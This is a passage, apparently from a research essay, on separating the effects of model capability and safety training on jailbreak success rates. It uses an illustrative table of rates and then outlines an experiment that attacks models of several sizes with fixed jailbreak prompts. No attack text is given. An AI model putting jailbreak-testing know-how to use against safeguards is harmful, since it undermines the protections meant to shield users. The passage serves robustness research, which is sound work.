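In this example, the jailbreak success rate drops from 60% for an older, weaker model with light safety training to 10% for a newer, stronger one with heavy safety training. Heavy training lowers the rate by 35 points for the weaker model and 45 for the stronger one, while greater capability lowers it by only 5 points under light training and 15 under heavy training. A researcher who compared only the first and last of these models could mistakenly credit the whole 50-point drop to capability. Capability matters more under heavy training here, as it would if larger models learned more from the same safety data.

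Filling in such a table with real results would require models of several sizes from one family, each available with light or heavy safety training. Researchers would attack them all with the same fixed prompts, leave out any guard models and grade how useful the answers were. The tests of Qwen2.5 chat models come fairly close, but the developer hasn't disclosed enough to confirm that every size received the same training.

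Even training both models on identical safety data wouldn't fully separate the effect of spare capability from that of safety training, because the larger model may learn more from the data. Researchers could address this by reducing the larger model's reasoning time after safety training until it does no better than the smaller one on difficult harmless tasks. Reducing reasoning time is preferable to removing layers, because models aren't trained to run with layers missing. Most of the larger model's advantage in resisting jailbreaks should then disappear if it came from spare capability, but remain if it came from learning more in safety training.
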